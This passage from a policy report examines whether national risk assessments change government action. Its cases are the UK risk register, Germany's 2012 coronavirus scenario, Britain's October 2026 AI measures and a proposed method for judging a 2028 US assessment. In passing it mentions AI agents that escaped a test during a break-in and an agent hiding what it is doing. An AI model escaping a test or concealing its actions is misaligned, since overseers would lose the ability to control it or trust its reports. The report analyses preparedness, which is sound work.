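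The UK government described its later reforms in a July 2025 update. They included panels that challenge the assumptions behind each risk, a review of how the assessment could give more prominence to alternative scenarios, and internal plans for every catastrophic risk that set out when the Cabinet Office takes charge. The government also planned a national pandemic exercise for that autumn, then one large emergency exercise every year until 2030. A risk becomes a priority for an exercise if officials sharply raise its impact score, which is a good rule because it connects a score to an action.

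The same mistake is possible with AI. The 2026 register includes cyber attacks and sudden digital failures. Planners could prepare well for both and still have no plan for an AI agent that hides what it is doing, or for a hospital whose staff no longer know how to work without its software.

### The German scenario of 2012

German officials came much closer to describing what happened. A federal law requires the interior ministry to report to the Bundestag, the national parliament, on a risk analysis every year. The 2012 analysis, which members received in January 2013, included a scenario in which an imaginary coronavirus called "Modi-SARS" caused a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, led the work on the scenario.

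In the scenario, the virus passes from animals to people in Asia, and travellers carry it to Germany before anyone has recognised it. Three waves follow over three years, until a vaccine is available. About six million people are ill at the peak of the first wave, and at least 7.5 million die in total. The writers warned that manufacturers could not meet the demand for protective equipment and disinfectant. They judged that an event like this would happen once in 100 to 1,000 years.

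Members of the Bundestag received the analysis for information, and the law did not require them or the ministry to act on it. Germany's sixteen states handle most disaster planning and hospitals, so no single office was responsible for responding to the finding. When Covid-19 arrived, clinics ran short of masks, as in the scenario. The federal government decided to create a national reserve of protective equipment in June 2020, more than seven years after the warning.

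The scenario may have been too extreme to be persuasive. Its virus killed about one in ten people who fell ill, a far higher rate than Covid-19's, and a budget official who read "once in 100 to 1,000 years" could reasonably have focused on a more likely risk. But the shortage of masks did not depend on how deadly the virus was, and a small reserve would have cost little.

Judging the 2012 analysis by the outcome would have been misleading. Germany had recorded about 9,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of June 2020, compared with more than 40,000 in Britain, which has a smaller population. The usual explanations are Germany's many laboratories, its early testing and its local health offices, all of which would have existed without the analysis.

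### Where Britain's October measures came from

On 12 October 2026, British ministers announced several measures on advanced AI. Officials would draw up plans for serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies report near misses (incidents that almost caused harm) and the law deals better with loss of control. The government would also use AI to look for security weaknesses in more of its own software. Someone who had argued for an AI entry in the register would hope for changes like these, so their origins are worth tracing.

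| Measure | Earlier official warning | Incident or test | Commitment in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use of AI to find weaknesses in government software | Cyber attacks in the July 2026 register | Two pilots that dealt with 1,352 weaknesses | An urgent extension |
| Plans for incidents with AI agents | Loss of control in the unpublished AI risk register | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Three public bodies are developing them |
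| Reporting of near misses | None in the published registers | The same break-in, in which agents escaped a test | Under consideration |
| Loss of control in the cyber bill | The unpublished register; digital failure in the July register | The same break-in | Under consideration |

Several facts point to incidents and testing as the cause. Narayan's statement did not mention any risk register. It referred to a 7 September statement about agents that act on their own, made less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The extension of the software work follows directly from the two pilots. The unpublished register had covered loss of control by February 2026 at the latest, yet when members of Parliament asked about preparations that month, ministers cited research and described no plan for an incident. The register's contents are therefore unlikely to explain what changed between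 February and October.

There is also evidence that the registers had an influence. Ministers rarely cite a register when they announce a policy, so the lack of a citation is little evidence against it. The statement came from the Cabinet Office, which also publishes the National Risk Register, and officials who had written about water, energy and digital failure in July would have known what the cyber bill left out. The Government Office for Science had also published five AI scenarios in July. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes them as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures". The AI Security Institute had been studying whether models could evade human control since long before the summer. Narayan's own explanation was that agents were increasingly being used more widely and with less supervision.

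Politics may explain the timing better than either. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July, and the wider work on AI now belongs to a taskforce that reports directly to him, led by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. New leaders like to show that they have changed course, as Cohen found with American reviews. Ministers had announced the cyber bill in 2024, before any of this.

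Most likely, the summer's incidents and the change of prime minister created the demand for action, and years of official work on AI made it possible to respond with specific proposals within three months. The registers probably played a small part in that preparation. A parliamentary committee could help settle the question by asking for the AI risk register as it stood in June 2026 and the advice that officials gave ministers before 7 September.

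On the other three questions, the measures do moderately well. Officials had named loss of control in advance, though not in public. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the digital department are involved in the response plans, but Narayan did not say which of them would be in charge during an incident, and he gave no budget or completion date. The government is acting before an AI agent has seriously harmed a British essential service, which is better than Germany or Britain managed with pandemic equipment. In Cabinet Office material from the same day, officials warned that a major incident with AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. That is a good reason to finish the plans quickly, and they would count as a change only once finished.

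Incidents prompted the measures, so the measures mostly deal with incidents and do much less about slow-building risks. They would help the government learn about a near miss at a water company, but they do not require anyone to measure how far water companies depend on AI or what share of AI-written code people read.

### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reached a similar conclusion about British risk management as a whole. In *Risk management in government* (18 November 2026), its auditors found that many public bodies had improved, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. Bodies varied greatly in how far they used risk information to make decisions, handled risks that cross organisational boundaries, and responded to new threats. The auditors thought better tools were necessary, but that leaders also had to encourage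 people to raise concerns and had to use what they learned when setting priorities and budgets.

This resembles the American homeland security review, where descriptions of risk improved but spending changed little. Officials can redesign a scoring method without taking money from anyone. The progress still matters, because a minister cannot act on a risk that nobody has described properly. But a new panel or template is evidence of effort, and anyone judging an assessment's influence should look at what governments did afterwards.

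By December, outsiders were still advising Burnham's government on how to prepare, as in the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026). The October announcements evidently had not persuaded everyone that the country was ready.

### Signs that an exercise is failing

Most of the warning signs are visible in published documents, and a reader can check for them in an afternoon using two editions of the assessment and a government budget.

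| Sign | How it shows in the documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A subject vanishes | A heading in one edition has no successor and no explanation in the next | Climate change in the 2025 US threat assessment |
| Everything is a priority | The text has no ranking and no item that will receive less | The first US homeland security review |
| One scenario stands for many dangers | Plans repeat the register's assumptions word for word | Pandemic influenza in Britain |
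| Replies recycle old policy | The policies in the reply are older than the finding | Much of the Treasury's 2025 reply on fiscal risks |
| Promises have no end point | Commitments use "explore" and "consider", without dates or sums | The British AI measures of October 2026 |
| Lessons stay open | The same actions appear as incomplete years after an exercise | Exercise Cygnus |
| The government marks its own work | A recommendation is "closed", and no outsider has checked it | Two Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations |
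| Nobody knows the cost | The entry has an owner but no spending total | Severe space weather |
| Money ignores the text | Budget shares are the same before and after | The US armed services |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Ministers can reasonably say they will "consider" action three months after an incident, but not if they are still saying so two years later. A subject may disappear because the danger has passed. The most serious combination is probably a single scenario with a large budget, because everything looks healthy. Britain's pandemic plan had an owner, a strategy, a stockpile and regular exercises, and someone checking only for activity would have approved it.

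Readers can easily check for repeated wording by comparing two editions and marking every sentence about AI that has not changed. Some repetition is useful, especially in definitions and indicators. But if the description of the danger is identical after four years of major change in AI, the authors have probably not reassessed it.

### Judging the 2028 assessment

The American assessment needs a record of what departments were doing before they saw it. The outgoing officials' note of 12 January 2029 comes too late, because agencies receive the draft on 1 September 2028 and may start to act on it immediately. GAO should therefore ask each department that will own a finding to list, by 31 July 2028, its existing AI policies and planned spending. Anything in the January note but not in the July list could be an effect of the draft or a response to the election.

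| Question | Record for the 2028 edition |
|---|---|
| Did GAO name the risk? | The numbered finding and its date |
| Did anyone get the job or the money? | The signed reply of June 2029 and the budget line of February 2030 |
| Did anything change before the harm? | A dated list of actions in each annual update, next to a dated list of incidents |
| Would it have changed anyway? | The July 2028 list, comparisons with organisations outside the policy, and interviews in 2032 |

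The National Academies committee should judge in 2032 whether the assessment changed what governments did, because GAO would be assessing its own work if it did so. The committee should interview officials, as Tama did, including some who rejected a finding, and trace where the money went, as Cohen did.

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce accepts the finding on human oversight, and the government stops buying software for its own hospitals unless a person has read the AI-written changes. In 2028, people read 34% of the AI-written changes to software in both federal and private hospitals. By 2032, they read 60% in federal hospitals and 20% in private ones. Under the old trend, the figure would have been 11% in both. These figures are illustrative.

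The simplest estimate of the rule's effect is the gap of 40 percentage points between federal hospitals, at 60%, and private hospitals, at 20%. This assumes that something else, such as pressure from insurers, raised private hospitals nine points above the old trend of 11%. But suppliers often sell the same software to both groups, so the rule may have helped private hospitals too. If it caused all of their extra improvement, its effect in federal hospitals was the full 49 points above the old trend. The committee should report the range of 40 to 49 points and check whether the timing of the improvement suggests other explanations. If an AI failure had shut a federal hospital in 2030 and most of the improvement came after it, the failure would explain much of it.

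This would show that the rule worked. To credit the assessment with the rule, the committee would have to find that the rule was not on the July 2028 list and that officials remember the finding as a reason for it. A rule that the department had already drafted would not count, even if it worked.

An assessment should get some credit when a secretary rejects a finding but explains why and names the evidence that would change the decision, because Congress can then debate those reasons. Cohen suggests that a review may matter less for its answers than for the discussion it starts. GAO should report these refusals separately from changes in policy, so that debate cannot make up for a lack of action.

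Congress would have three editions to judge before the mandate ends on 31 December 2038. If by then the owners had made no changes to plans, rules or budgets beyond those already on their lists before each edition, Congress should let the assessment lapse or redesign it. The indicators would still be worth keeping, because they cost less than the full report and other people might use them better.
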